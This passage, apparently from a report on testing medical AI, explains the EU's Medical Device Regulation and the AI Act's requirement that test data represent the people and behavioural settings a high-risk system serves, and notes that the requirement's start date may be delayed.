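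The European Union has the most specific rules. Its Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation for the device's intended purpose. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds that the data used to test a high-risk system must be sufficiently representative of the people who will use it or be subject to it, and must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting. The AI Act's data requirements do not yet bind makers of medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. "Behavioural" could reasonably include patients who hide their drinking or insist on their own diagnosis, but this is not explicit in the Act.
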